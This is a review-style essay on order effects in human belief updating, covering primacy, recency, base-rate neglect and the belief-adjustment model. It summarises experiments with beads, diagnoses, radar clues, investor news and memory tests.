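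Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to what one knew before the latest evidence. The name comes from problems in which people ignore how common something is. Benjamin and colleagues apply it to every prior belief, including one the judge formed from earlier evidence. They show that over a long series the influence of each item fades exponentially, so the judge's belief always rests on the equivalent of a limited number of items and never settles. With a weight of 0.88 on the prior belief and 0.53 on each new item, even an endless run of agreeing items moves the judge only as far as about 4.4 items (0.53 / 0.12) would move a Bayesian. If each item favours the claim by 60 to 40, the belief never passes 0.86.

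Such a judge can look like someone who thinks the world is changing. In an example from Benjamin and colleagues, a fan believes that a team's ability is fixed and is trying to estimate it. A few recent wins push the fan towards thinking the team has always been good, so the fan expects more wins. After a few losses, the fan thinks the team has always been bad.

The weighted-prior model differs from the contrast rule in a testable way. Under the contrast rule with evaluation encoding, a supporting item never lowers the belief. With underweighted priors, a weak supporting item can lower a strong belief, because discounting the old belief lowers it more than the new item raises it. Benjamin and colleagues find this pattern in an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. People learned that a coin had a 90% chance of being biased towards heads and then that 6 of 10 spins had come up heads.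 The median answer was 70%, while Bayes' rule gives 95%.

For consistent evidence, the contrast rule predicts no order effect, while the weighted-prior model predicts slight recency. With w₁ = 0.88 and w₂ = 1, and two items worth +2 and +1 in base-2 log odds, the judge ends at 2.76 if the stronger item comes first and 2.88 if it comes last. An experiment could easily miss a gap this small, so finding no order effect for consistent evidence would do little to distinguish the models.

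### A test with beads

Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, tested the weighted-prior model in two online studies. Participants saw two boxes of beads, one mostly green and one mostly blue, in proportions of 51:49, 60:40 or 90:10. A computer picked one of the boxes at random and drew eight beads from it, one at a time. Participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each box was, before the first bead and after every bead, and then chose a box. They knew the hidden box stayed the same throughout, and every bead drawn remained on the screen. They could lose $5 of a $10 payment for an inaccurate answer.

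The 55 rounds included mirrored pairs of sequences with the same number of majority beads, meaning beads of the colour that filled most of the hidden box. These beads came mostly early in one sequence and mostly late in the other. In the most lopsided pairs, all five majority beads came first in one sequence and last in the other. For a 60:40 box, a Bayesian ends at a probability of 0.69 with either sequence. A judge with w₁ = 0.88 and w₂ = 0.51, the values Ashinoff and colleagues used in their simulations, ends at 0.50 when the majority beads come first and 0.63 when they come last.

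The first study analysed 151 people and found clear recency. Final estimates for the correct box were higher when the majority beads came late, and the gap grew as the sequences became more lopsided and the evidence became stronger. Participants' log odds also moved less when a bead agreed with what they already believed, whereas a Bayesian's would move by the same amount every time. Of ten models, the best had one prior weight and a separate evidence weight for each bead proportion. Prior weights varied considerably between people but tended to be below 1, and participants with lower prior weights showed more recency (correlation −0.60).

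The second study replicated these results in 116 people who scored high or low on a questionnaire about unusual beliefs, such as a sense that magazines carry messages meant for them. High scorers had lower prior weights on average, but the two groups did not differ in the gap between mirrored sequences, which measures recency directly. The link to beliefs outside the laboratory therefore depends on the fitted prior weight.

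The exclusions probably made the recency look slightly weaker than it was. In the first study, Ashinoff and colleagues removed five people whose answers seemed to depend only on the latest bead, the most extreme form of recency. They took this as a sign that those people had not engaged with the task. Another six seemed to answer according to whichever colour was ahead, which would produce no recency.

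### Why a reasoner might discount its own beliefs

Ashinoff and colleagues considered two reasons for underweighting a prior. Participants may have suspected that the box could change, despite the instructions. People may also have only imprecise access to their own earlier belief, in which case it would be sensible to trust that belief less.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a judge's possible log odds are normally distributed around zero with variance V, and recalling them adds normally distributed random error with variance N. The best guess at the original belief is the recalled value multiplied by V / (V + N). If N is a seventh of V, the multiplier is 0.875, close to the 0.88 in the experiments. In the full theory, by Rava Azeredo da Silveira and Michael Woodford, a person can reduce the error with more mental effort but has to weigh that effort against the consequences of being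 wrong.

The theory predicts that people who discount their priors more should also answer less consistently, because the same noise causes both. Ashinoff and colleagues combined the two studies, with 267 people, and measured how much each person's answers varied when they saw the same sequence of beads again. The answers of people with lower prior weights did vary more (a correlation of −0.46). The version of the changing-world explanation that they simulated does not predict this link, although they note that other versions might.

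Carelessness could also make answers vary, but Ashinoff and colleagues argue against this explanation. They simulated participants with random response errors as large as those in the data, and the errors did not bias the fitted prior weights. The result is still a correlation between people, because the study did not experimentally make anyone's memory noisier. The noisy-belief model cannot fit the data better than the weighted-prior model, because it reduces to the same equation, but it also predicts how consistent people will be. Since the beads stayed in view, the noise must be in the belief and not in memory for the evidence.

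The noise account can also explain why recency would depend on how often people answer. If people update only when someone asks for a judgment, every extra question discounts the earlier evidence again. With w₁ = 0.88, a judge who answers after each of eight items gives the first item 0.41 of the weight of the last, while one who answers only after each block of four gives the first block 0.88 of the weight of the second. This fits Qiao and Lagnado's finding of recency only when people answered after every item. But the noise account cannot explain primacy in a single final answer, because a single update weights all the items equally.

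### Recency that adjusts to the task

If recency is a response to change, it should grow when recent events are more informative and shrink when they are less so. Jones and Sieck (2003) tested this in *Learning Myopia*. In the first experiment, 100 students diagnosed 150 imaginary patients, choosing between two made-up diseases on the basis of three symptoms, and learned the right answer after each. The probability that the next patient had the same disease as the last was 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group, so the hazard rate H was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

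An ideal diagnostician would lean towards the previous patient's disease in the 70% group, ignore it in the 50% group and lean away from it in the 30% group. The students' recency shifted in the right direction, as the previous patient's disease had more influence in the 70% group than in the 50% group, and less in the 30% group. Three established models of category learning had predicted the same recency in all three groups, because in those models recency is a fixed by-product of learning or forgetting.

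The adjustment was incomplete, because some recency remained in the 50% group, where the previous patient was irrelevant. Students in this group gave the previous disease a probability about 15 percentage points higher when that patient had shown exactly the same symptoms.

A second experiment, with 237 students and 300 patients, used probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%. It added a group in which a disease was more likely if the last patient had it but less likely if the patient before that had it. An ideal diagnostician would use both facts, but these students responded almost the same way as the group with no dependence, as if the opposite signals had cancelled out. Jones and Sieck conclude that people learn whether the current case tends to match the recent ones overall, without tracking each earlier case separately.

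Their task shows that the weight people give to recent events is partly learned, although it does not test order effects in the strict sense because it presents a stream of different patients. Jones and Sieck suggest that people come to the laboratory expecting neighbouring events to be related, as illnesses are during a flu outbreak. This expectation would explain the recency in the 50% group. They admit that such claims about purpose are hard to test directly.

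### When early evidence counts for more

No hazard rate between 0 and 0.5 produces primacy, since the rule either keeps old evidence in full or discounts it. A low rate can, however, make a judge slow to notice a change. Suppose someone sees 20 items that each favour a claim by 1.5 to 1, followed by items that count against it just as strongly. A judge who assumes H = 0.1 gives the claim a probability below 0.5 after three contrary items. One who assumes H = 0.01 needs eight, and one who assumes the truth never changes needs 21.

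The last judge weights every item equally, which is not primacy, but this gives early evidence too much weight for judging what is true now. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, people faced sources of evidence that switched at a rate of 0.083 in some blocks and 0.167 in others. When they interacted with the source, they behaved as if the rate were 0.115, versus 0.191 in the comparison condition, and needed more contrary evidence to change their minds. This made them more accurate in the stable blocks and less accurate in the volatile ones.

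A learner in a stable world is also right to grow more confident, up to a point. In *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning*, 16 people predicted which of ten targets would give a reward. Good performance meant ignoring most small errors when the best target rarely moved (H = 0.02) but the rewards were noisy, and responding to them when the target moved often (H = 0.35) and the rewards were exact. A learner estimating a fixed average should likewise make smaller adjustments over time. As with Anderson's averaging rule, primacy begins only when those adjustments shrink faster than the evidence justifies. In the weighted-prior model this corresponds to a w₁ above 1, which a few of Ashinoff and colleagues' participants had. At a w₁ of 1.1, the first of eight items counts almost twice as much as the last.

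Another explanation is that early evidence changes how people interpret later evidence. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled this in 1999 as confirmatory bias, in which people sometimes mistake evidence against their current view for evidence in its favour. Suppose a judge combines evidence correctly but misreads contrary items 30% of the time. If the judge sees one item for a claim and then an equally strong one against it, the two cancel out in 70% of cases, and both seem to support the claim in the other 30%. On average, the judge's belief therefore favours whichever item came first.

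Primacy is more defensible when it comes from doubting a source that contradicts strong earlier evidence. An ideal reasoner would also doubt that source, but would treat it as a reason to doubt the earlier one too. A judge who updates the probabilities of every combination of claim and source reliability together reaches the same final belief in either order. Primacy appears only when the judge decides partway through how to interpret the evidence and does not reconsider.

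Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, formally models what happens when people settle early. The model concerns ambiguity, where a person cannot commit to one set of probabilities and considers several theories at once. After each piece of news, the person drops any theory whose probability for that news falls below a threshold, set as a fraction of the best theory's probability, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. At a threshold of 0 the person never drops a theory, and at 1 they keep only the theories that predicted the news best.

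Kovach's example can be told as a crime with four suspects. The detective's theories range from one in which all four are equally likely to be guilty to one in which their probabilities are ¼, ⅛, ½ and ⅛, with mixtures in between. The threshold is 1, so the detective keeps only the theory that best predicted the evidence. If the detective clears suspect 4 first, that is the theory favouring suspect 3, because it gave suspect 4 only a ⅛ chance of guilt. Clearing suspect 3 then leaves suspect 1 at ⅔ and suspect 2 at ⅓. If the detective clears suspect 3 first, the theory of equal chances survives instead, and clearing suspect 4 then leaves suspects 1 and 2 at ½ each.

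The facts are the same in both cases, but the detective cannot bring back a theory after dropping it. Lowering the threshold for the first piece of news to 6/7 or less removes the order effect in this example, because every theory then survives that news. Kovach shows that only a threshold of 0 guarantees that order never matters, and that the rule produces primacy but not recency. This is a theorem about an idealized decision-maker, with no data on whether people drop theories in this way.

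### Whether these accounts can be wrong

A researcher can find a rational explanation for almost any order effect. Recency might reflect a changing world or a noisy memory, and primacy might reflect confidence or theories dropped too soon. *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model* (Zinn, 2018) shows how flexible the mathematics can be. One extension of the model gives each item an exponent that depends on its position in the series, so the equation can describe either primacy or recency but doesn't predict which will occur.

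The best defence of these accounts is that the more specific ones predict when order effects should change. The hazard-rate model predicts that recency grows as the hazard rate, H, rises from 0 towards 0.5. Jones and Sieck's version of the argument predicts that the previous case counts for less when outcomes tend to alternate. If noisy beliefs cause recency, people who answer less consistently should show more of it. Kovach's rule predicts that primacy disappears when people keep all their theories. An experimenter can set the hazard rate, the number of questions or the range of theories in advance, which leaves less room to choose an explanation afterwards.

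Bayesian accounts have more support for recency than for primacy. Experiments have varied the hazard rate and the dependence between outcomes, and people have adjusted in the predicted direction, though imperfectly. In *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, the hazard rates that people seemed to assume were furthest from the true ones when change was frequent. At the high rate, their accuracy was typically 0.29 below an ideal learner's, compared with 0.11 at the low rate and 0.04 at the intermediate rate. The confidence and ambiguity accounts of primacy have much less support, because testing them requires changing how settled a person's view is while keeping the evidence the same.

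## Experiments on when people answer and how long the series is

Hogarth and Einhorn tested their model in five experiments, published with it in 1992. Participants read a short scenario suggesting, for example, that a new coaching programme might have improved a baseball player's hitting, or that a bad connection might have caused a stereo speaker's fault. They then judged how likely the suggested cause was, given further evidence for or against it. Conflicting evidence produced recency, and evidence that all pointed one way produced no order effect.

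Both results match the model, but the experiments tested only part of it. Each scenario gave a few items of evidence, and each item was a small piece of narrative rather than a single adjective or number. For short series of complex items like these, the model predicts the same result for either response method. Testing its bolder predictions, about response method and long series, required other materials.

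### Consistent and conflicting evidence

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* retested the predictions for short series. Some experiments compared different groups, and others compared each person's own judgments. The paper found recency for conflicting items and tested whether confusion was the cause by training some participants to understand the task fully and assess each item better. Those participants still showed recency.

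In the within-person comparisons, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart two items were in subjective value, whether or not they pointed in the same direction. A strong and a weak item supporting the same claim could therefore also produce recency, contrary to the model's contrast rule with evaluation encoding.

The adjustment towards each item's value that Lopes described would produce this pattern. Suppose a judge always moves a fixed fraction w of the way from the current belief to the value of the new item. For two items with values a and b, the gap between the two orders is then w² × (a − b), whatever the starting belief. If w is 0.5, items worth 0.9 and 0.2 give a gap of 0.175, and items worth 0.9 and 0.6 give a gap of 0.075.

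Under the contrast rule, the gap for a fully sensitive judge is the product of the two strengths. Items of +0.3 and −0.3 give 0.09, while items of +0.5 and −0.1 give 0.05, although the items in each pair are 0.6 apart. An experiment that varied the relative strengths of the two items but kept the distance between them fixed could distinguish the two rules.

Ibrahim and Shehata, by contrast, found no order effect for consistent evidence. In their three experiments, 120 students from two MBA courses judged the value of an asset from a detailed case. Only mixed information produced an order effect, which was recency, as the model predicts. The two studies may disagree because their participants encoded the evidence differently. An effect for consistent evidence may also be hard to detect, because two favourable items usually differ less in value than a favourable and an unfavourable one.

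Ibrahim and Shehata also tested a prediction from a 1985 version of the model that people reach a more extreme belief when they process consistent items together than when they process them one at a time. Einhorn and Hogarth called this a dilution effect. It would happen if people added the strengths of the items and then made one adjustment. For example, two items of +0.4 would take a fully sensitive judge from 0.5 to 0.90 in a single adjustment of 0.8, but only to 0.82 in two steps. Ibrahim and Shehata found no significant difference between the two ways of processing.

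### One answer or several

Ibrahim and Shehata found recency effects for mixed information whether people responded after each item or only at the end. This is consistent with the model if the items are complex, as those in an asset valuation case probably are.

In other studies, recency disappeared when people answered only once. Mita and Almilia (2019), in *Examining belief-adjustment model and investors overconfidence on investment decision making*, gave nonprofessional investors good news followed by bad, or the reverse. Those who responded step by step showed recency, and those who responded only at the end showed no order effect. The children in Schlottmann's study and Qiao and Lagnado's participants behaved in much the same way.

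These null results are hard to reconcile with the model, which always predicts either primacy or recency for a short, mixed series with a single answer. Primacy and recency could cancel out across the group if some people updated as they read and others combined everything at the end. People might also weight the items evenly when they make only one update, as the noisy-belief account implies. A group average cannot distinguish these explanations.

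Primacy with a single answer is easier to find when the items are very simple. *Number averaging behavior* noted that experiments with lists of personality traits had always found primacy when people responded only at the end, and tested numbers for that reason. Sullivan's larger and more recent experiments found a small primacy effect for traits. So answering after every item fairly reliably produces recency in short, mixed series, but there is much weaker evidence that the effect reverses to primacy when the same people judge the same materials with a single answer.

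### Experiments that pay for accurate answers

A story about a faulty speaker has no correct probability, so a researcher can compare people's answers under two orders but cannot say which is closer to the truth. Economists usually use artificial tasks with a known answer and pay people for accuracy. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025), participants saw four signals about which of two states was true, one at a time, and stated a probability after each. In the two main versions, both states were equally likely at the start, and each signal was correct 60% or 80% of the time.

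Every participant saw several sequences in which three signals agreed and one conflicted, and the position of the conflicting signal varied. A Bayesian would give the same final answer for every position, 0.69 with the weaker signals and 0.94 with the stronger ones.

Only a quarter to a third of participants showed an order effect. Their final belief in the better-supported state was 25 to 57 percentage points lower, depending on the version of the task, when the conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier. Many of them ended up favouring the wrong state, as if the last signal had outweighed the three before it. Most other participants showed no order effect in almost any comparison. An average over all participants would therefore have wrongly suggested that people in general show moderate recency.

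The contrast rule does not fit this minority well. For a fully sensitive judge who starts at 0.5 and gives every signal a strength of 0.4, the final belief is 0.54 if the conflicting signal comes fourth, 0.70 if it comes third and 0.79 if it comes second. The predicted recency effect therefore grows gradually as the conflicting signal comes later. Sarnoff's participants instead showed a large drop when it came last and essentially no difference between the earlier positions. They overreacted to the conflicting signal, then corrected themselves as soon as the next one arrived. Sarnoff cites similar findings by Kieren and colleagues, whose participants overreacted to a signal that broke a streak and returned roughly to their initial belief after the next signal.

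Sarnoff also tested an assumption that the belief-adjustment model shares with Bayes' rule, that the current belief summarizes everything learned so far. In a separate task, Sarnoff gave the same participants a prior probability and one signal, with priors spaced five percentage points apart. Almost every update in a sequence could then be matched with one the same person made from the same probability and signal. The only difference was whether the person had formed the prior belief over the sequence or been given it.

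The two updates differed, even among participants who showed no order effect, so the current belief was not a complete summary. These participants reacted more to agreeing signals and less to conflicting ones when they were partway through a sequence. This made their stated beliefs more extreme by up to 15 points, about as much as one extra signal would add. In a further comparison, one group began with a prior of 0.6, and another began at 0.5 and saw a signal that should have moved them to 0.6. Sarnoff kept only the people in the second group who correctly moved to 0.6, and they still reached more extreme beliefs than the first group after the same later signals.

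The most likely reason is that people keep track of the whole set of signals. Two signals for a state and one against are worth the same as a single signal for it, but participants gave beliefs 4 to 10 points higher when more signals had accumulated, even after Sarnoff controlled for their starting belief. A judge who anchors only on the last stated probability would not show this difference. The weighted-prior model also assumes that people rely only on their last belief, and it too fitted the answers poorly after the first update. Schlottmann's finding that children form a stable belief alongside their short-lived recency also supports this explanation.

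Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, used only two signals, which let them separate the effect of order from other mistakes. Participants received the signals either together or one after the other, with either the more accurate or the less accurate one first. Order cannot explain errors made when the signals arrived together, and these errors grew when both signals were more accurate or when the gap in accuracy was wider.

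The reason is that probabilities combine nonlinearly. Suppose two signals disagree, and one is correct 70% of the time and the other 60%. The state favoured by the better signal then has a probability of 0.61. If the signals are instead correct 95% and 85% of the time, that probability rises to 0.77, even though the gap between them is still ten points. People don't fully account for how much more informative the better signal is.

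Agranov and Reshidi found recency in both easy and difficult problems when the signals came one after the other. In easy problems, people made the fewest errors when they saw both signals together. In difficult problems, seeing them in sequence could improve accuracy, because recency could offset people's tendency to give the better signal too little weight.

Agranov and Reshidi's results also connect recency with base-rate neglect. They took one set of probabilities from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1973 study of the bias, in which people learn the base rate before the other evidence. When Agranov and Reshidi turned the base rate into a signal and showed both signals together, people's answers no longer differed detectably from the answers Bayes' rule gives. Turning the base rate into a signal but keeping the sequence made no difference on average. Much of the neglect in this kind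 of problem therefore seems to come from the base rate arriving first.

### Practice with feedback

Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, tested whether order effects disappear with practice. They had 40 students use a simplified naval radar display to judge whether an unknown plane approaching their ship was friendly or hostile. The two clues were whether the plane was on a commercial air route and whether it identified itself as commercial when the ship radioed a warning. Each clue was right 80% of the time. The plane was friendly 94% of the time when both clues were favourable and 50% of the time when they conflicted.

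Half the students always received the route first, and half always received the radio reply first. They made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. They learned most of the probabilities but trusted a favourable radio reply less than they should have. Their decisions still showed some recency. When the route was unfavourable and the reply favourable, students who received the reply last called the plane friendly more often. The opposite conflict produced a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

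The students then filled in a questionnaire about a plane that was off the commercial routes but replied that it was commercial, and rated how likely it was to be friendly after each clue. Those who read the favourable reply last gave clearly higher final ratings than those who read it first. They had practised on 50 planes with feedback and still showed the recency that the belief-adjustment model predicts, so learning how often clues are right does not by itself determine how someone will combine them in sequence. Zhang and colleagues also ran a standard learning rule on the same 50 cases. The rule estimated the chance of a friendly plane at 0.53 and 0.49 for the two kinds of conflict, close to the true 0.50, but it cannot represent which clue came first.

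Later work by the same group found that, in a similar task, recency appeared at the start of training, shrank as training went on and then disappeared. The group built a computer model, UECHO, that also shows an order effect while confidence is low and none once confidence has grown. On this view, recency reflects reasonable expectations about an environment whose uncertainty the person has not yet learned. Jones and Sieck similarly suggested that people arrive at the laboratory expecting neighbouring events to be related.

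*Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) makes it difficult to accept that order effects generally fade with practice. It reports three experiments, with planes, routes and identification, in which participants classified a series of examples and stated their belief before receiving feedback. Order effects persisted, and the results generally agreed with Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. Practice with feedback can probably remove recency under some conditions, but 50 trials were not enough in the 1996 experiment, and experienced judges may still show it.

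### Long series

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted a force toward primacy in series of 17 or more items. Of their predictions, this one matters most to people who judge long records, and researchers have tested it least. Pinsker (2011) tested it directly with company news in three experiments, the first two with undergraduates and the third with real nonprofessional investors. According to *An Examination of Order Effects on Investors' Judgments in an Emerging Market* (El-Gazzar, Saleh and Ibrahim, 2018), one series had ten good disclosures followed by ten bad ones, or the reverse, and the other had twenty of each.

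Pinsker found recency rather than primacy in every condition of every experiment. The recency was strong in the series of 40 but, according to El-Gazzar and colleagues, weak in the series of 20. In the longer series, investors who received the news one item at a time showed more recency than those who received it all together.

The contrast rule predicts the growth of recency with length if people remain sensitive throughout. With items of strength 0.1, the gap between the two orders is 0.42 for ten items of each kind and 0.77 for twenty. Pinsker suggests that sensitivity did not fall much. The experiment with real investors indicated that they actively look for information, which can keep their attention from flagging. This explanation reconciles the results with the equation, but the prediction about long series still lacks support in the setting where it was tested most directly.

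Recency may also be reasonable when people judge company news, because a share price depends on the firm's current state, and firms can change, as the water in the well could. This explanation would fit Pinsker's result less well if the participants had been judging something fixed.

Trading may change the pattern again. Daigle, Pinsker and Pitre (2015), in *The impact of order effects on nonprofessional investors' belief revision*, gave nonprofessional investors a long series of disclosures in an experimental market. El-Gazzar and colleagues summarize the result as primacy that gave way to recency over time. Falling sensitivity should have the opposite effect, because a judge who grows less responsive should move away from recency as the series continues.

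El-Gazzar and colleagues report strong primacy in their own experiment, but the series were short and the evidence is weak. They ran three markets with seven postgraduate students each. The students traded shares in a fictitious firm over three periods and received two items of news before the second period and two before the third. One market received the bad news first, one received the good news first, and one received a good and a bad item each time.

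| Market | Average price before the news | After the first two items | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news first | 119.5 | 134.9 | 126.5 |
| Bad news first | 126.8 | 119.6 | 124.6 |
| Mixed news | 122.5 | 121.9 | 124.2 |

El-Gazzar and colleagues compared each market's final price with its opening price. The price rose by about 7 where good news came first and fell by about 2 where bad news came first, so the first news seemed to have more influence. But the opening prices differed by about 7 before anyone heard any news, although all three groups had the same information about the firm, and the final prices were only 2 apart. With a single market for each order, the difference in the changes may come more from the opening prices than from the order of the news. El-Gazzar and colleagues also cite Tuttle, Coller and Burton (1997), who found significant recency with short series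 in earlier laboratory markets.

Johnson, Jurney and Rodgers (2015) found that investors' response to an earnings announcement, in both experimental markets and historical share prices, depended on whether the previous revision of analysts' forecasts had been good or bad news. They interpreted this as a sign of primacy under end-of-sequence processing. But no one asked the traders in the historical data for a single answer, so they inferred the response method from the same pattern it is meant to explain.

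The clearest primacy effect in a large body of information comes from a study of product choice. Rey, Le Goff and colleagues (2019), in *The primacy order effect in complex decision making*, gave participants 48 sentences about four cars, 12 for each, and then asked which car they would buy. Two of the cars had exactly the same good and bad features, but one had its good features at the beginning and the other at the end. People strongly preferred the car whose good features came first, and none noticed that the two cars were identical. In a second experiment, the other two cars had more good features than the identical pair, and the preference remained strong.

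The series had 48 sentences in total, but only 12 were about each car, and the model counts 12 as short. When items are simple and people give a single answer, the model predicts primacy in short series as well as long ones. The result therefore supports the general direction of the model's prediction but doesn't show that length matters. Choosing between four cars also requires the buyer to remember which feature belonged to which car, unlike rating one thing.

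Research on causal learning might have filled the gap, since its participants usually watch many cases before they judge. But *Primacy in causal strength judgments* found few systematic studies of order, and their results conflicted, with one finding recency, one primacy and one no effect. The better-controlled experiments with a single judged object therefore provide little direct evidence of a force toward primacy in long series, and Pinsker's results go against it.

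The experiments below are ordered from the shortest series to the longest. In seven of the ten, people saw eight items or fewer. Only Pinsker and Daigle et al. gave people a long series about a single thing.

| Study | Items | Presentation and response | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Rating after each item | Recency |
| Agranov and Reshidi | 2 | Signals one after the other | Recency |
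| Sarnoff | 4 | Probability after each item | Recency in a quarter to a third of people |
| Schlottmann | 4 | Judgment after each item, or once | Recency, or none |
| El-Gazzar and colleagues | 4 | Trading after each pair of items | Reported as primacy |
| Qiao and Lagnado | 8 | Probability after each item, or after each block of four | Recency, or none |
| Ashinoff and colleagues | 8 | Probability after each item | Recency |
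| Rey and colleagues | 48, with 12 for each car | One choice at the end | Primacy |
| Pinsker | 20 or 40 | News item by item, or all together | Recency |
| Daigle and colleagues | Long series | Trading in an experimental market | Primacy, then recency |

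## Experiments comparing impressions with memory for the evidence

Since the 1960s, researchers have compared recall with judgment to test whether order effects simply reflect memory. After 48 sentences, for example, the people who preferred the car with its good features first may have remembered those features best. If memory explains the effect, the items people recall best should also be the ones that moved their judgment most. Studies have often found a mismatch, in which people may recall the last items best and still judge by the first ones.

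Norman Anderson, who developed the averaging rule, and S. Hubert published an early comparison in 1963. People heard lists of personality adjectives and rated the person described, and some also had to recall the words. Those asked to recall the words remembered the last ones best, yet people who only gave a rating showed primacy. The primacy largely disappeared when people did both, perhaps because the recall task made them pay more attention to the later words. Anderson and Hubert concluded that people store an impression separately from the words that produced it. *Affect and Memory*, a dissertation on the same question, notes that several studies have found primacy in impressions alongside recency in recall.

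If people store an impression separately from the evidence, they should keep it after forgetting the evidence, and a later test of Anderson and Hubert's model supports this. After 48 hours people had forgotten many of the traits on their lists, but their impressions were as accurate as those of people who answered immediately. There were still small correlations between retention of the traits and accuracy of the impressions, so the separation may not be complete.

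### The same recall with different order effects

Dreben, Fiske and Hastie (1979), in *The independence of evaluative and item information*, varied the response method and measured recall. Eighty undergraduates read four items of information about each of several people. Three groups rated the person after every item and recalled the items after the last rating. Between items, one of these groups rated unrelated traits, one did maths problems, and one had no interruption. Two more groups gave a single rating after the fourth item, and only one of them then recalled the items.

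The groups that rated after every item showed recency, and the groups that rated once showed slight primacy. Recall hardly differed between conditions. Every group that had to recall the items remembered the first and last ones best, the usual serial-position curve. Memory for the items therefore cannot explain why one response method produced recency and the other primacy.

This is also one of the few experiments in which changing only the response method reversed the order effect, as the belief-adjustment model predicts for short, mixed series of simple items. But the primacy was slight, and the study appeared 13 years before the model, so it did not test a prediction made in advance.

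Dreben and colleagues also found only low, nonsignificant correlations between how well people recalled an item and how much weight it had in their impression. Each group had only about 16 students, so the study may have lacked the statistical power to detect a relationship. The difference in shape between the two curves is better evidence that recall and impression formation are separate processes.

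### Online and memory-based judgment

Other studies did find that people's judgments matched what they recalled. Hastie and Park (1986) attributed the disagreement between studies to whether judgments were online, formed as the information arrived, or memory-based, formed afterwards from what people could recall.

Whether people know beforehand that they will have to judge matters most. An interviewer forms an opinion of an applicant while listening, but a passenger who overhears the same conversation on a train has no reason to, and has to think back if someone later asks whether the applicant would suit the job. In a similar experiment by Hastie and Park, participants heard a five-minute recorded conversation between two people, then rated how suitable one of them was for a job and recalled what they could. The measure of memory was the share of recalled arguments that were favourable.

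Hastie and Park distinguished five accounts of how memory and judgment might be connected. The accounts differ in the correlation they predict between what people recall and how they judge.

| Account | What happens | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The judge relies on whatever evidence comes to mind | Positive |
| Biased retrieval | The judgment influences which evidence the judge later recalls | Positive |
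| Biased encoding | An early judgment influences which later evidence the judge stores | Positive |
| Incongruity-biased encoding | The judge remembers evidence better if it conflicts with the early judgment | Negative |
| Independent processing | The judge stores the impression separately from the evidence | None |

The availability account describes memory-based tasks, where Hastie and Park found a direct correlation between memory and judgment. Any of the other four accounts could apply to an online task, so the theory makes no firm prediction there, but studies of online tasks usually find no correlation.

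Later researchers used instructions to produce one kind of judgment or the other. *Impression Formation*, a dissertation with three experiments, compared people who read to form an impression with people who read only for comprehension. Recall correlated strongly with judgment in the comprehension group but not in the impression group, even though the impression group recalled more. Better recall therefore doesn't mean that a judgment depends on what was recalled.

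When McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton (1994) gave some participants instructions that favoured neither kind of processing, those participants made more online judgments about individuals than about groups, presumably because people expect an individual to have a consistent personality. Telling people in advance that they will have to give a judgment should encourage online processing, but what they are judging also matters.

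The distinction also affects which order effects to expect. An online judgment should follow the judge's updating rule, such as the contrast rule. Someone judging from memory should give more weight to the items that are easiest to recall at the time of the question, so the order effect can change with time. Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues, in *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, describe a 2009 experiment by Montgomery and Unnava in which people read about a holiday that either improved or got worse, with events ranging from a bad sunburn to an enjoyable festival. They did not know exactly what they would have to judge. Those who rated the holiday straight away preferred the improving version, while those who rated it after a delay preferred the one that got worse, because the delay had made the later events harder to recall. The belief-adjustment model cannot predict this reversal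 because it has no term for a delay between the last item and the answer.

### Learning over 24 days

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, long enough to test the distinction but too short to show what happens when people forget most of the evidence. Rottman and Zhang measured both judgment and memory over almost a month. Participants imagined taking a medicine that might affect their arthritis pain or dizziness. On each of 24 occasions, they saw a picture of a place, such as a gym or a flower shop, and learned whether they had taken the medicine that day. They predicted whether they would have the symptom and then found out.

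The medicine made no difference in one half of the series, but in the other half it raised the chance of the symptom from one in six to five in six. Some participants saw the effect grow stronger and others saw it disappear. Every participant completed two versions with different medicines. One took place in a single sitting with about 15 seconds between events, and the other ran on their phone with one event a day. The analysis covered 186 people.

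At the end participants judged how strongly the medicine affected the symptom, whether they should keep using it, its average effect over all 24 days, and how likely the symptom would be the next day with and without it. They also estimated how many days of each type there had been. Then they saw the pictures again in random order and, for each one, had to recall what had happened on that day and which day it was.

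| Measure | All events in one sitting | One event a day |
|---|---|---|
| Five judgments of the medicine | No order effect | Recency in four of the five |
| Memory for what happened each day | Strong primacy, no clear recency | Neither |
| Memory for which day it was | Both, with stronger primacy | Both, but weaker and about equal |

Judgment and memory therefore followed different patterns in both versions. In the single sitting, people remembered the first events best but gave the two halves about equal weight in their judgments. Over 24 days, their judgments showed recency, although they remembered the last event no better than those in the middle.

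The difference between the two schedules is less certain, since none of the five direct comparisons was statistically significant in the main analysis. The recency over 24 days also does not look like a sensible adjustment to a medicine whose effect changes over time. Such an adjustment should be clearest when people predict the next day, but that was the only question without significant recency. Recency was strongest when people were explicitly asked for the average over all 24 days.

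The single sitting also gave a different result from *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, where 17 students saw 40 cases in a row and then rated how strongly a plant caused a reaction, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 17 when the cases suggesting that the plant caused the reaction came first and −3 when they came last, which is primacy. Those students answered once at the end, whereas Rottman and Zhang's participants made a prediction at every event. Earlier research on causal learning found that repeated judgments tend to produce recency, so the predictions may have offset some primacy. The relationship also changed less in Rottman and Zhang's study.

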